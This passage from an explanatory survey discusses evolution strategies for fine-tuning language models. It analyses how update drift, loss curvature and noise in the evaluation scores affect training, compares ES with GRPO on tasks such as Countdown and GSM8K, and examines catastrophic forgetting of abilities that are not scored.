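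*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* tuned the two methods more evenly. It used a Bayesian search to choose two settings for GRPO and two for its low-rank version of ES, then ran both on Countdown with a 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV model and a population of 256. ES again outperformed GRPO. The paper also compares its 72.9% for a 7-billion-parameter RWKV model with Qiu and colleagues' 66.8% for ES and 52.8% for GRPO, but their figures are for a Qwen model, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

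Accuracy on a single attempt can also hide a loss of variety in a model's answers. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right, to test a model's coverage, or how many problems it can solve at all. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) uses pass@k to compare ES with reinforcement learning on models of up to 32 billion parameters, and argues that ES improves coverage. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also claims that ES gives broader coverage than GRPO. It reports that running the two methods one after the other gave similar results in either order. On four harder maths benchmarks, ES followed by GRPO solved 79.2% of problems at the largest k, against 78.2% for the reverse order.

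### Are good models common nearby?

One explanation is that a pretrained model has many better models close to it, so even 30 random guesses will find some. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured this as solution density, the probability that a random perturbation raises the score by at least a chosen margin. They perturbed Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using σ = 0.005. The density rose steadily with model size for several margins. Most perturbations of the small models lowered the score.

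When Gan and Isola scored 500 perturbed models on seven tasks, the ones that gained most on one task often lost on others. Their small experiment with curves suggests that this variety comes from pretraining. They perturbed a small network built to continue curves and tested it on a straight line. Without pretraining, no perturbation helped. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, some perturbed networks continued the line much better than the original. After pretraining on lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect, so it had little to gain.

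If good models are this common, random guessing should work without any updates. Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, draws thousands of perturbed models, keeps the 50 that score best and combines their answers by vote. With the same training compute, it mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES on models of up to 8 billion parameters, but each answer requires running all 50 models. Better formatting accounted for part of the gain, both for RandOpt and for some of the methods it was compared with.

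But solution density doesn't explain a whole ES run. Dailey and colleagues tracked how many perturbed models outscored the current one while they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Sudoku and Countdown. Many did at first, but partway through training the share fell to about zero, and the model still kept improving. When they reduced σ from 0.001 to 0.00025 or less, some perturbed models beat the current one again, but training made much less progress. Abundant good models may explain why the first steps are easy and why RandOpt works, but ES can evidently improve the current model even when none of its 30 perturbed models beats it.

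The method needs some perturbed models to be less bad than others. Dailey and colleagues took 300 directions and scored each at several distances from the current model. Directions that lost less at large distances usually also did better at small ones. Geometry partly explains this. With 7 billion weights, the lengths of random perturbations vary by less than a thousandth of a percent. If quality falls off equally in all directions, every perturbed model loses almost the same amount, and subtracting the mean score removes that loss from the comparison.

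### Signal and drift in one step

The size of the useful part of an update is easy to work out if the scores are exact and the score is locally a straight line. Each perturbation zₙ splits into a component along the gradient, of size uₙ, and a sideways remainder. Both are random: uₙ comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and so does each of the d − 1 sideways components. Only uₙ affects the score, which is

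current score + σ|g|uₙ

Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, σ|g|, leaves a z-score of approximately uₙ. The update is therefore (α/N) · Σ uₙzₙ, which has two parts:

- **Signal.** Along the gradient, the update is (α/N) · Σ uₙ². The average of uₙ² is 1, so the average signal is α for any N.
- **Drift.** In each sideways direction, the update adds N products of unrelated random numbers. These average to 0 with variance α²/N. Over d − 1 directions, their combined length is about α√((d − 1)/N).

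For a model with d = 7 billion parameters and a population of N = 30, the drift is about 15,000 times as long as the signal, so the update is within 0.004 degrees of perpendicular to the gradient. A larger population shortens the drift but doesn't lengthen the signal.

The ratio improves over a run because signal adds up while drift partly cancels. If the gradient kept the same direction for 500 steps, the total signal would be 500α, but the drift would grow only by a factor of √500, or about 22. The drift would still be nearly 700 times as long as the signal. Measurements of trained models are consistent with this. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), cited by Dailey and colleagues, found that the total movement of the weights matches a random walk to within a few percent. Qiu and colleagues could barely distinguish the weight changes in their Countdown models from a random walk.

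The same arithmetic shows why ES adds all the perturbations instead of following the best one. The largest of 30 values of uₙ is about 2.04 on average. Shrinking that perturbation by a factor of √30, to the length of a normal ES update, leaves a signal of 0.37α, whereas adding all 30 gives α at the same length. When Dailey and colleagues followed only the best direction, the model improved, but clearly more slowly.

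### Why the drift does so little harm

On a perfectly straight slope, drift would cost nothing, because moving sideways doesn't change the score. The cost comes from curvature. If Q is the matrix of curvature, a change Δ in the weights loses ½ΔᵀQΔ compared with the straight-line prediction. The drift moves every weight independently with variance α²/N, so the terms that involve two different weights average to zero. What remains is the sum of Q's diagonal entries, called its trace and written tr Q, which is the total curvature over all directions. The expected change in quality from one step is approximately

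α|g| − (α²/2N) · tr Q

The number of weights doesn't appear in this formula. It matters only if extra weights add to the total curvature.

Suppose that models perturbed with σ = 0.001 score 10 percentage points below the current one on average. A perturbation loses (σ²/2) · tr Q, so tr Q is 200,000. With α = 0.0005 and N = 30, an update loses 1/120 as much, or 0.08 points, because it is about 11 times shorter than a perturbation and the loss depends on the square of the length. A step that gains more than 0.08 points from its signal improves the model, even if all 30 perturbed models were far worse.

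Curvature also weakens the signal. Some perturbations score badly because they happen to point in sharply curved directions, which has nothing to do with the gradient. This reduces the signal from α to

α|g| / √(|g|² + (σ²/2) · tr(Q²))

A larger population doesn't help with this, but a smaller σ does, as long as the scores are exact.

According to the formula for the expected change, a step helps on average when N exceeds α · tr Q / (2|g|). Beyond that point, adding more perturbations brings smaller and smaller gains. Dailey and colleagues checked this on saved Sudoku models by drawing 30 separate updates for each population size. The average improvement levelled off around N = 30, while the updates kept getting shorter.

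They conclude that a population of 30 already gives the largest possible improvement per step, but that is true only for the step length α they used. A larger population allows longer steps. If we ignore the weakening of the signal, the best α is N|g|/tr Q, and the gain is then N|g|²/(2 tr Q), which keeps rising with N.

### Effective rank and low-dimensional curvature

This calculation also shows where the classical factor of d comes from. An exact gradient step gains |g|²/(2L), which is tr Q/(NL) times the best gain from ES. If the curvature equals its maximum L in every direction, tr Q is dL and ES is d/N times slower, as in the worst-case bound. If most directions are nearly flat, tr Q is much smaller than dL, so ES is slower by a much smaller factor than d/N.

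Malladi and colleagues used this idea to explain MeZO. The effective rank, r, is the ratio tr Q/L. If 1,000 directions have a curvature of 1 and the rest have none, r is 1,000 whether the model has 7 million weights or 7 billion. Under their assumptions, MeZO is slower than gradient descent by a factor of roughly r/N instead of d/N. The proof requires low effective rank throughout the region a step might reach. They based this assumption on earlier studies of curvature in neural networks and didn't show that it holds for the large models they trained.

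A low effective rank also doesn't guarantee fast progress, because it compares zeroth-order training with gradient descent. A few very sharply curved directions can lower r by raising L, which slows gradient descent without making ES any faster. ES's own progress depends on the size of the total curvature relative to the slope.

*The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that a small set of sharply curved directions accounts for most of the improvement in fine-tuning, and that this set doesn't grow in proportion to model size. If so, many different perturbations would help, because each only needs a suitable component along those directions. This fits earlier studies of intrinsic dimension, which found that fine-tuning can succeed within a small random subspace of the weights, and that larger models need fewer dimensions.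 It also fits studies of other neural networks that found a few directions with high curvature and many with almost none.

There is less direct evidence for language models. Liang and colleagues perturbed Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on three reasoning benchmarks and found that small populations still contained improvements at every size, but they didn't measure the full range of curvatures. Their hypothesis predicts this result, but so does Gan and Isola's account. Liang and colleagues also point to rewards that rise and later fall during training, but this pattern may have other causes.

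Counting the curved directions could be misleading, because billions of tiny curvatures can add up to a large total. In the example above, an average curvature of only about 0.00003 per weight would give a total of 200,000. Measuring tr Q itself in models of different sizes would be a more useful test. This requires only scores, since the average loss from a perturbation is (σ²/2) · tr Q when the quadratic approximation holds.

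### What would break the argument

The argument fails if total curvature grows with the number of weights. A model ten times larger with the same average curvature per weight would have ten times the loss from drift and need ten times the population to keep the same step length and slope.

Total curvature can also change during training. Dailey and colleagues found that larger perturbations of the original Qwen model hardly changed the average score, although they made individual scores vary more. After 100 training steps, larger perturbations clearly lowered the average, and after 500 they lowered it further. A population that is large enough at the start may therefore be too small later. The slope matters just as much, because standardised scores keep the updates the same length even as the gradient shrinks. Near a peak, the loss from drift can therefore exceed the gain from the signal.

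The method also needs some slope. If a task is so hard that every perturbed model fails every prompt, all the scores are equal and the method can't improve the model, however flat the surroundings are. Pretraining usually solves this by bringing the model close enough for some perturbations to change a few answers. Pretraining isn't always necessary, since Dailey and colleagues saw the same pattern of improving models and worse perturbations in an image classifier with random initial weights. But that network had only 60,000 weights, so the result is weak evidence about training a large model from scratch.

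Finally, tr Q describes only the score used in training. A direction that is flat for Sudoku may be sharply curved for translation or general knowledge, and the drift still moves the model along it. The calculation can therefore show that an update is safe for the trained task, but not how it affects the model's other abilities.

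## What does error in the scores do to each update?

With exact scores, an ES step moves a distance α along the gradient on average, however few models the program tries. Noisy scores shorten that distance, because some perturbed models score well by luck and the update moves towards them. The distance shrinks more when the error is larger relative to the real differences in quality between the perturbed models. The simplest case is independent error with standard deviation s.

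### Noise in the two-point estimate

If the two scores in a two-point estimate contain errors e₁ and e₂, the estimate gains an extra term:

z · (e₁ − e₂) / (2σ)

The difference e₁ − e₂ has variance 2s². Dividing by 2σ turns this into s²/(2σ²), and multiplying by z spreads it over all d weights. On average, noise therefore adds

d · s² / (2σ²)

to the squared error of the estimate. Halving σ quadruples this amount, because the real difference between the two scores shrinks with σ while the error stays the same size.

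In the two-weight example, the scores at σ = 0.1 were −0.82 and −1.22, which gave a slope of 2. If s = 0.1, the measured slope has a standard error of 0.7. At σ = 0.01, the true scores would differ by only 0.04 and the standard error would be 7, so the measured slope would have the wrong sign about 39% of the time.

The noise from score error grows with d, the number of weights, but so does the scatter from using random directions, which is about d|g|² for a single direction. The ratio of noise to scatter is therefore s²/(2σ²|g|²), whatever the size of the model. Since σ|g| is the standard deviation of the quality differences that the slope produces, noise exceeds the scatter only when s is more than about 1.4 times that standard deviation.

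Noise also reduces the benefit of dropping mirrored pairs. Kaya and Hashemi's unpaired method halved the squared error for the same number of evaluations, but their calculation covers only the scatter. The noise term is the same for both methods, because a pair halves the noise variance in each slope, while the unpaired method averages over twice as many slopes. If s equals σ|g|, dropping the pairs cuts the total squared error by a third instead of a half, and by a smaller fraction as the noise grows.

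### How much of an ES step survives

ES standardises the scores, so noise affects it differently. In the model of Dailey and colleagues, the score of perturbed model n on a straight slope is

current score + σ|g|uₙ + error

where uₙ is the perturbation's component along the gradient. The error raises the standard deviation of the scores from σ|g| to √(σ²|g|² + s²). Dividing by this larger number shrinks the part of the z-score that reflects uₙ, and the average signal falls from α to

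ασ|g| / √(σ²|g|² + s²)

The drift stays at α√((d − 1)/N). The fraction of the signal that remains is κ = σ|g|/√(σ²|g|² + s²), which equals the correlation between the perturbed models' scores and their true quality.

For example, suppose the perturbed models have true accuracies of around 50%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and each model answers its own random set of prompts. The last column uses Dailey and colleagues' approximation for a straight slope and a population of 30.

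| Prompts per model | s, in points | Signal that survives (κ) | Chance that a step goes uphill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 27% | 92% |
| 200 | 3.5 | 49% | 99% |
| 800 | 1.8 | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 3,200 | 0.9 | 91% | over 99.9% |

With 50 prompts, noise accounts for 93% of the variance in the scores, yet each update keeps more than a quarter of its signal. Using 16 times as many prompts makes each update only 2.75 times as productive.

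Noise in the scores reduces the gain from a step but not the loss from drift. In the earlier example with a total curvature of 200,000, each step lost 0.08 points to drift. With the same settings (σ = 0.001, α = 0.0005, N = 30) and perturbed models that differ by 2 points, the signal adds 1 point per step with exact scores and 0.27 points with 50 prompts, so the model still improves. Later in training the slope is usually gentler, and the perturbed models may differ by only 1 point. The signal then adds 0.5 points with exact scores, 0.25 with 800 prompts and 0.07 with 50. At 50 prompts, this gain is smaller than the loss from drift, so the average step makes the model slightly worse.

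### Giving every model the same prompts

Training programs usually give the whole population the same prompts at each step, so much of the error from the choice of prompts is shared and cancels when the program subtracts the mean. For two models that get different marks on 10% of prompts, as in the earlier example, sharing prompts reduces the error in their comparison as much as using five times as many would. If every pair of perturbed models differs on 10% of prompts, sharing raises κ from 27% to 53% with 50 prompts, and from 75% to 93% with 800.

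Shared prompts should also reduce the harm from small perturbations, since models with closer weights ought to disagree on fewer prompts. This may not help much in practice. Dailey and colleagues found that accuracy is jagged at very fine scales, which suggests that even tiny changes to the weights flip some answers.

### Steps that never get shorter

Standardising has a less welcome effect when the scores contain little information. The squares of the N z-scores always add up to N, whatever the scores were. In a space with billions of dimensions, random perturbations also have almost the same length and are almost perpendicular to one another. The length of an update is therefore always very close to

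α√(d/N)

For a model with 7 billion weights, α = 0.0005 and N = 30, each update has a length of 7.6, about an eleventh of the length of a perturbation at σ = 0.001. An evaluator that returned random numbers would produce updates of the same length, so someone monitoring only update length could not tell that the model had stopped learning.

In such a run, the weights would follow a random walk. After 120 steps, the model would be about as far from its starting point as a single perturbed model is. With the total curvature from the earlier example, it would have lost about 10 points of accuracy by then.

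MeZO multiplies each perturbation by the measured slope without standardising, so errors in the slope make its steps longer on average. Near a peak, the steps would shrink towards zero if the scores were exact, but noise stops them shrinking below an average length proportional to s/σ. In both methods, a model near its best weights therefore keeps moving at random unless the trainer lowers the learning rate.

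### How large should the perturbations be?

Larger perturbations produce larger differences in quality, which are easier to distinguish from error. On a perfectly straight slope, the best σ would be as large as possible. Curvature sets a limit, because the losses in sharply curved directions act like additional noise, with a variance of (σ⁴/2) · tr(Q²). When Dailey and colleagues include both effects, the signal becomes

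α|g| / √( |g|² + (σ²/2) · tr(Q²) + s²/σ² )

The middle term under the root grows with σ, and the last term shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

σ* = (2s² / tr(Q²))^(1/4)

The best scale, σ*, therefore only doubles when the error becomes four times as large. A moderate mistake in σ is also tolerable. According to the formula, a value twice or half as large as σ* reduces the signal by at most 31%, while a value four times too large or too small can reduce it by 65%.

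Dailey and colleagues tested this trade-off by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Sudoku for 300 steps at different values of σ, with all other settings fixed. Training worked best at intermediate values, which supports the general shape of the formula. Checking the formula's value for the best σ would also require estimates of s and tr(Q²), and they leave open whether these can be estimated reliably during a run. The predicted value probably also falls as training goes on, since curvature seemed to rise during their runs.

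The noise in these experiments came from fine roughness in the accuracy itself rather than from random sampling, because the models used greedy decoding and, in the main runs, answered the same 800 problems at every step. Dailey and colleagues found this roughness with 800 problems as well as with 50.

Using more prompts can reduce this kind of error because each prompt then contributes less to the score, but repeating a measurement on the same prompts can't. More perturbations also help, since each one lands at a different point on the jagged surface and its error is nearly unrelated to the others' errors.

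### Progress when every perturbed model is worse

The best σ can easily be so large that no perturbed model beats the current one. This happened partway through Dailey and colleagues' runs with two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen and OLMo 2, yet both kept improving.

Their mathematical model predicts how far behind the perturbed models fall. At σ*, the average loss to curvature is equal to

½ · √R · √(1 − κ²)

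standard deviations of the population's scores, where R = (tr Q)²/tr(Q²). R is another measure of how many directions share the curvature. If 100 directions are equally curved and the rest are flat, R is 100. With κ = 0.5, the average perturbed model then scores 4.3 standard deviations below the current one, and a population of 30 would almost never include a better model. The update still works because subtracting the mean removes the loss they share.

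Dailey and colleagues conclude that effective training produces, as a by-product, populations in which every perturbed model is worse than the unperturbed one. Such populations don't prove that training is effective, though, because a σ far above σ* also produces them, and at that σ curvature hides most of the signal.

Noise can also hide the effect. With smaller batches of Sudoku problems, more of the perturbed models appeared to beat the current one, because errors spread the models' scores further apart. A perturbed model that wins on a small batch may therefore have won by chance. These comparisons mostly used the training problems, though Dailey and colleagues say the effect can also occur on held-out problems.

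### Repeat the measurement or try more perturbations?

A trainer with a fixed number of measurements can measure each perturbed model several times, with new prompts each time, or measure more perturbed models once each. Averaging m measurements per model reduces the noise variance from s² to s²/m but also divides the number of models by m.

If the trainer can choose the best α for each population, more perturbations are always better. The largest possible gain from one step in Dailey and colleagues' model is Nκ²|g|²/(2 tr Q). For a budget of B measurements, and ignoring the noise from curvature, this gain is proportional to

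B / (m · σ²|g|² + s²)

The gain is largest when each model is measured once (m = 1), because a new perturbation helps to average out both the noise and the drift, while a repeat measurement reduces only the noise. The difference is small when noise dominates. In the example with 50 prompts, s² is 12.5 times σ²|g|², so measuring each model twice lowers the gain by only 7%.

The answer changes if α stays fixed. The table compares five ways to allocate 480 measurements, each on 50 prompts, with the same slope and total curvature as in the earlier example.

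| Use of the budget | α | Expected gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| One step with 30 models, 16 measurements each | 0.0005 | 0.67 |
| One step with 480 models | 0.0005 | 0.27 |
| 16 steps with 30 models each | 0.0005 | 3.0 |
| One step with 30 models, 16 measurements each | 0.0022 (best) | 1.7 |
| One step with 480 models | 0.013 (best) | 3.6 |

At α = 0.0005, repeating measurements is better than enlarging the population because 30 models already keep the loss from drift low. But taking 16 noisy steps is much better than either. The calculation assumes the slope stays the same over those steps and ignores curvature along the gradient, which would reduce the gain from very long steps. It also assumes every measurement takes the same time. Setting up a new perturbed model takes time, so 800 prompts on one model may take less time than 50 prompts on each of 16.

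Research on this choice is much older than language models. Classical ES usually rank the candidates by score and keep the best, and *Analysis of Different Types of Regret in Continuous Noisy Optimization* (2016) describes how noise leads to wrong rankings. In the example with 50 prompts, the top scorer among 30 perturbed models would score about 15 points above the average but be only 1.1 points better. One remedy is to repeat each measurement. Dirk Arnold and Hans-Georg Beyer proposed another, which is to use a larger population.

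Arnold and Beyer (2003), in *On the Benefits of Distributed Populations for Noisy Optimization*, also studied how many candidates to keep. Without noise, keeping more than the single best candidate found so far doesn't improve local performance. Earlier experiments had shown that keeping several different candidates can help markedly when there is noise, and Arnold and Beyer analysed a simple, idealised problem to explain why. The ES used for language models doesn't keep separate candidates, but it also avoids relying on a single winner, because it combines all the perturbations in one update.

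A fixed number of repeats per score can be enough if the noise fades quickly near the optimum. *Noisy Optimization* (2014) proves that, with enough repeats, an ES that converges quickly without noise can also converge quickly with such noise. Many evaluators don't meet this condition, because judges still disagree when a model is close to its best. The error eventually exceeds the shrinking differences between candidates, and the trainer then has to use more repeats, a larger population or shorter steps. *A Study on Noise Handling Schemes* looks at how quickly the number of repeats should grow on a simple test function, because users of existing methods have to tune that rate by hand.

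Another approach is to measure the noise during the run. *A Method for Handling Uncertainty in Evolutionary Optimization* does this for CMA-ES, a widely used ES that also learns which directions to perturb most. The method rescores some candidates and checks how much their ranks change, which takes only a few extra evaluations. If the noise is too high, the program can measure for longer or increase σ. JuliaHub's documentation for one CMA-ES package describes both options, with an example that raises σ by 10% each time.

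CMA-ES stores a matrix with d² entries, so it can't train all the weights of a large language model. The noise check would work with other ES methods, but the second scoring would need new prompts. With greedy decoding and the same prompts, the ranks would never change, and the check would wrongly find no noise.

### When the evaluator only states a preference

Some evaluators return comparisons instead of numbers. A person, for example, may find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to rate either one. Zeroth-order methods can use these comparisons, but errors in them affect the updates differently from errors in numerical scores.

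Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, convert preferences back into numbers. The current model and a perturbed one each produce an answer, and M raters choose between the two. A standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that a difference in quality Δ leads a share 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) of raters to prefer the better answer. Solving for Δ gives

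Δ = log( share / (1 − share) )

If 73% of raters prefer the new answer, Δ is about 1. The method averages Δ over many pairs of answers and uses this average as the difference in score between the two models.

This conversion introduces a bias. Suppose 90% of all possible raters would prefer an answer, but one small panel favours it 80 to 20 and another favours it unanimously. The two shares average to the correct 90%, but the unanimous panel's share of 100% gives an infinite Δ. Zhang and Ying cap extreme shares, which keeps the estimate finite but doesn't remove the bias. Asking more raters about each pair of answers reduces the bias, but collecting more pairs doesn't average it out. Small perturbations amplify the bias as they do ordinary noise, so Zhang and Ying's convergence proof requires fairly large perturbations.

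The proof also gives an upper bound on the number of human judgements, but the bound grows with the eighth power of d, so it is of no practical use for a language model. Zhang and Ying tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid, where an agent collects rewards and its policy has one adjustable number for each action in each square. In every update, 1,000 simulated raters judged each of 1,000 pairs, making a million judgements. The final policy earned 1.94 ± 0.09, compared with 1.80 ± 0.09 for PPO with a learned reward model. In a second setup, cutting the raters from 1,000 to 100 per pair lowered the result only from 2.13 to 2.02, though performance fluctuated more during training. The method therefore seems to need fewer raters than the theory requires, but the experiment is far from a realistic test with people and a language model.

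El Bakkali, Bouftini and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization*, don't estimate the size of the difference at all. Their method draws a random perturbation and asks the evaluator once whether the new model is better. If the answer is yes, it adopts the new model, and otherwise it keeps the old one. They prove that the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to

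k / (p²ε²)

- **k** is the number of independent directions in the weights that affect quality, which may be much smaller than d.
- **p** is the evaluator's advantage over a coin toss. It picks the better model with probability at least ½ + p.
- **ε** is the target for the gradient's length, averaged over the run. A smaller ε means getting closer to a point where quality stops improving.

An evaluator that is right 60% of the time has p = 0.1, and one that is right 75% of the time has p = 0.25. The less accurate one needs 6.25 times as many comparisons. The number of weights doesn't matter, because changes in the other d − k directions affect neither quality nor the evaluator's answer.

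Assuming a fixed advantage p is optimistic, because two nearly equal models are the hardest to tell apart. El Bakkali and colleagues also study an evaluator whose answers become less informative as the difference between the models shrinks. Here the evaluator also reports its confidence, and the method adds up several answers for each pair. The number of comparisons then grows as k²/ε⁴, so halving ε takes 16 times as many instead of four. The extra comparisons come from repeated questions about close pairs, which become more common as training nears a peak.

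The assumption about k is also strong. El Bakkali and colleagues tested the effect of k by fine-tuning language models with 110 to 355 million parameters to recognise paraphrases. They set k to measured intrinsic dimensions between 207 and 1,608, and the number of steps needed to match ordinary training fell roughly in line with k. But a small intrinsic dimension shows only that training can succeed within a small subspace, not that all other directions leave quality unchanged. The test also compared each pair of models by their losses on the same batch, so it doesn't show how well the method works with an unreliable judge. They tested that on six simulated control tasks with imperfect artificial raters, where the method was competitive with reinforcement learning from a learned reward model.

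Accepting or rejecting one model at a time would be a poor fit for the perturbations that work best in ES. Late in Dailey and colleagues' runs, every perturbed model was worse than the current one, so a perfect judge would reject them all, and a noisy judge would sometimes accept a much worse one. Smaller perturbations would include some better models, but the differences would be harder to judge. It might work better to have the judge compare the two models in a mirrored pair. Curvature makes both worse by the same amount, so the preference would depend on the slope even when both are worse than the current model.

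## Why can performance fall even when the score is sound?

Performance can fall even with a perfectly accurate evaluator, because each ES update moves the weights much further at right angles to the score's gradient than along it. Over a long run, this drift adds up. It can lower the training score once the early gains are over and damage abilities that the evaluator doesn't measure.

### Training scores that rise and then fall

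Liang and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 100 GSM8K problems for 500 steps, keeping the settings fixed during each run. With ES populations of 10, 20 and 30, the training reward rose quickly and then fell. With GRPO groups of 8, 12 and 30 answers, the reward followed a similar but noisier pattern.

The training score itself fell, so this isn't over-optimisation. Overfitting to those 100 problems can't explain the decline either, because it would have raised the models' score on them.

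The same thing happened when Liang and colleagues ran ES on Countdown for 2,000 steps. The score on held-out problems rose and fell along with the training score. Larger populations reached a higher peak, started to decline later and lost less, but the score still fell even with a population of 30.

### How drift produces a peak

Liang and colleagues explain the peak with a simple model of training near the best weights. They treat quality as quadratic there, so it splits into separate directions, each with its own curvature λ. A model whose weights are a distance x from the best position along one direction loses ½λx² in quality. Each training step pulls x towards zero and adds a random error:

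new x = (1 − αλ) · x + (ασ/√N) · ε

Here ε is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. Training removes the initial distance quickly in sharply curved directions, where the pull is strong, and much more slowly in weakly curved ones.

The random errors add the same variance, α²σ²/N, in every direction at every step. The pull grows with the distance, so the variance eventually levels off at

ασ² / (Nλ(2 − αλ))

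Multiplying by ½λ gives the eventual loss in quality from drift along that direction:

ασ² / (2N(2 − αλ))

When αλ is small, this is about ασ²/(4N) whatever the curvature, because a weakly curved direction loses less quality for the same drift but accumulates more of it. Curvature mainly affects the timing, because the variance takes roughly 1/(2αλ) steps to approach its final level.

Liang and colleagues simulated a case with 128 directions, 16 with a curvature of 1.0 and 112 with a curvature of 0.05. The table shows what their formulas give for this case with α = 0.1 and σ = 1. The 16 sharply curved directions start 0.5 away from their best position and the others start at theirs, so the score starts at −1, and the highest possible score is 1.

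| N | Step at which the score peaks | Peak score | Eventual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 24 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 27 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 32 | 31 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Training makes most of its progress in the sharply curved directions within about 20 steps, while drift in the other 112 directions keeps building up for several hundred steps. Those 112 directions account for only 26% of the total curvature but cause 87% of the eventual loss. Doubling the population roughly halves the fall after the peak but delays the peak by only three or four steps.

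The peak depends on the directions differing in curvature. If they all had the same curvature, the gains and the drift would level off at the same rate, and the expected score would only rise or only fall. The peak also depends on the starting point. If the weakly curved directions started far from their best positions, the slow gains from correcting them could outweigh the drift.

### How well does drift explain the fall?

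In a real ES run, drift does build up much like a random walk. The squared lengths of the updates add up, so after T steps the squared distance from the starting weights should be about

α²Td / N

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) derived this formula in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* and tested it in runs of 500 steps with N = 30 and α = 0.00075. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the formula predicted that the squared distance would grow by 75.4 per step, and they measured 72.7. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the prediction was 60.2 and the measurement 61.7. The large weight matrices followed the formula closely, but the small normalisation layers did not.

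This agreement shows how far the weights drift, but it doesn't show that the drift lowers the score, because a run with random scores would drift about as far.

Random perturbations give a better idea of the damage because drift over T steps typically changes each weight by α√(T/N), much like a single perturbation of that scale. Liang and colleagues perturbed the original 1.5-billion-parameter model 240 times at each of several scales and tested it on GSM8K. Average accuracy hardly changed at σ = 0.001, but fell by about 13 points from 80% at σ = 0.003. With the common setting of α = 0.0005, a random walk reaches that scale after 360 steps if N = 10 and after 1,080 if N = 30. Drift could therefore cause a large fall within 500 steps at N = 10, unless the training signal pulled the weights back. At N = 30, a fall that early would probably also require curvature to rise during training, as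 Dailey and colleagues observed on other tasks.

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* provides independent evidence that population size (N) matters. In its runs with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the smoothed GSM8K reward fell from 0.478 after 100 updates to 0.442 after 300 with N = 8, and from 0.502 to 0.494 with N = 16. Over the same period, it rose to 0.525 with N = 32 and 0.529 with N = 64. But the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which declined in Liang and colleagues' runs, improved over this period even with N = 8, so the decline also depends on other features of the run.

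The quadratic model leaves out several other things that could produce a peak. Curvature can change as the weights move, and a run can leave the region where the quadratic approximation holds. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this and show that random errors can carry a model over a barrier into a different region. Their noise term doesn't quite match ES with standardised scores, where the drift per step depends on α and N but not on σ. The two agree up to a constant factor if the trainer keeps α equal to σ/2, as Qiu and colleagues did, but if α stays fixed, raising σ doesn't increase the drift.

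The explanation is weaker for GRPO. After 100 ES steps on Countdown, the weights of Hoy and colleagues' Qwen model had moved a distance of 87.3, compared with only 1.0 after GRPO training on the same task. The distance in the GRPO runs stopped growing after about 50 steps, although this may partly be because the learning rate decreased throughout training. GRPO's random errors could still do damage if they fell mostly in sharply curved directions. The reward curves for ES and GRPO have a similar shape, but that doesn't show that performance declined for the same reason in both.

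### Abilities that nobody is scoring

On the trained task, the gradient pulls the weights back when drift lowers the score. There is no such pull for an ability that the evaluator doesn't measure, except where that ability depends on the same weights in the same way. If Q′ is the curvature of the unscored ability, the expected loss from drift after T steps is about

(α²T / 2N) · tr Q′

This loss grows with every step, even after the training score has levelled off.

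Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 200 Countdown problems, with N = 30, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005, and also tested the checkpoints on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. ES came close to its best Countdown accuracy after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. Abdi and colleagues attribute the drop to the large ES updates, which changed nearly all the weights, whereas GRPO left about 95% of them almost unchanged.

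That comparison may be flawed, because GRPO had a small KL penalty to keep it near the original model and ES had none. Hoy and colleagues removed the penalty. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on four tasks in turn, using 200 prompts and 100 ES steps for each. The table shows its accuracy in percent on MMLU, a broad knowledge test not used in training, and on Countdown, the first task. The Countdown figures are averages over three runs.

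| After training on | MMLU, ES | MMLU, GRPO | Countdown, ES | Countdown, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 77.5 | 77.5 | 20.8 | 17.2 |
| Countdown | 77.0 | 77.0 | 74.5 | 69.2 |
| Mathematics | 76.2 | 77.5 | 75.4 | 70.3 |
| Chemistry | 74.6 | 78.0 | 72.7 | 70.7 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 73.8 | 78.3 | 64.9 | 70.5 |

GRPO kept its MMLU accuracy without a KL penalty, so the penalty isn't necessary to preserve it. Under ES, MMLU accuracy fell by 0.5, 1.3, 2.9 and 3.7 points after 100, 200, 300 and 400 steps. This is roughly the steady decline that the formula predicts, although the training task also changed. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3, but with only 541 prompts either change could be due to chance.

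Abdi and colleagues think ES is poorly suited to models that have to keep learning new tasks, but Hoy and colleagues think it can compete with GRPO in this setting if the trainer limits the number of steps. When they used 300 steps per task instead of 100, accuracy on individual tasks was higher, but the model lost much more of what it had learned earlier.

Part of the disagreement comes from the length of the runs. Abdi and colleagues trained on a single task for up to 500 steps, long after the gains had ended, whereas Hoy and colleagues moved to the next task after 100. But the amount of drift can't explain the whole difference. By the formula α√(T/N), each weight drifted by about 0.0020 in Abdi and colleagues' run and by 0.0027 over Hoy and colleagues' four tasks, yet Hoy and colleagues' model lost only 3.7 points on MMLU. Drift may harm their larger model less, or it may affect MMLU less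 than HellaSwag.

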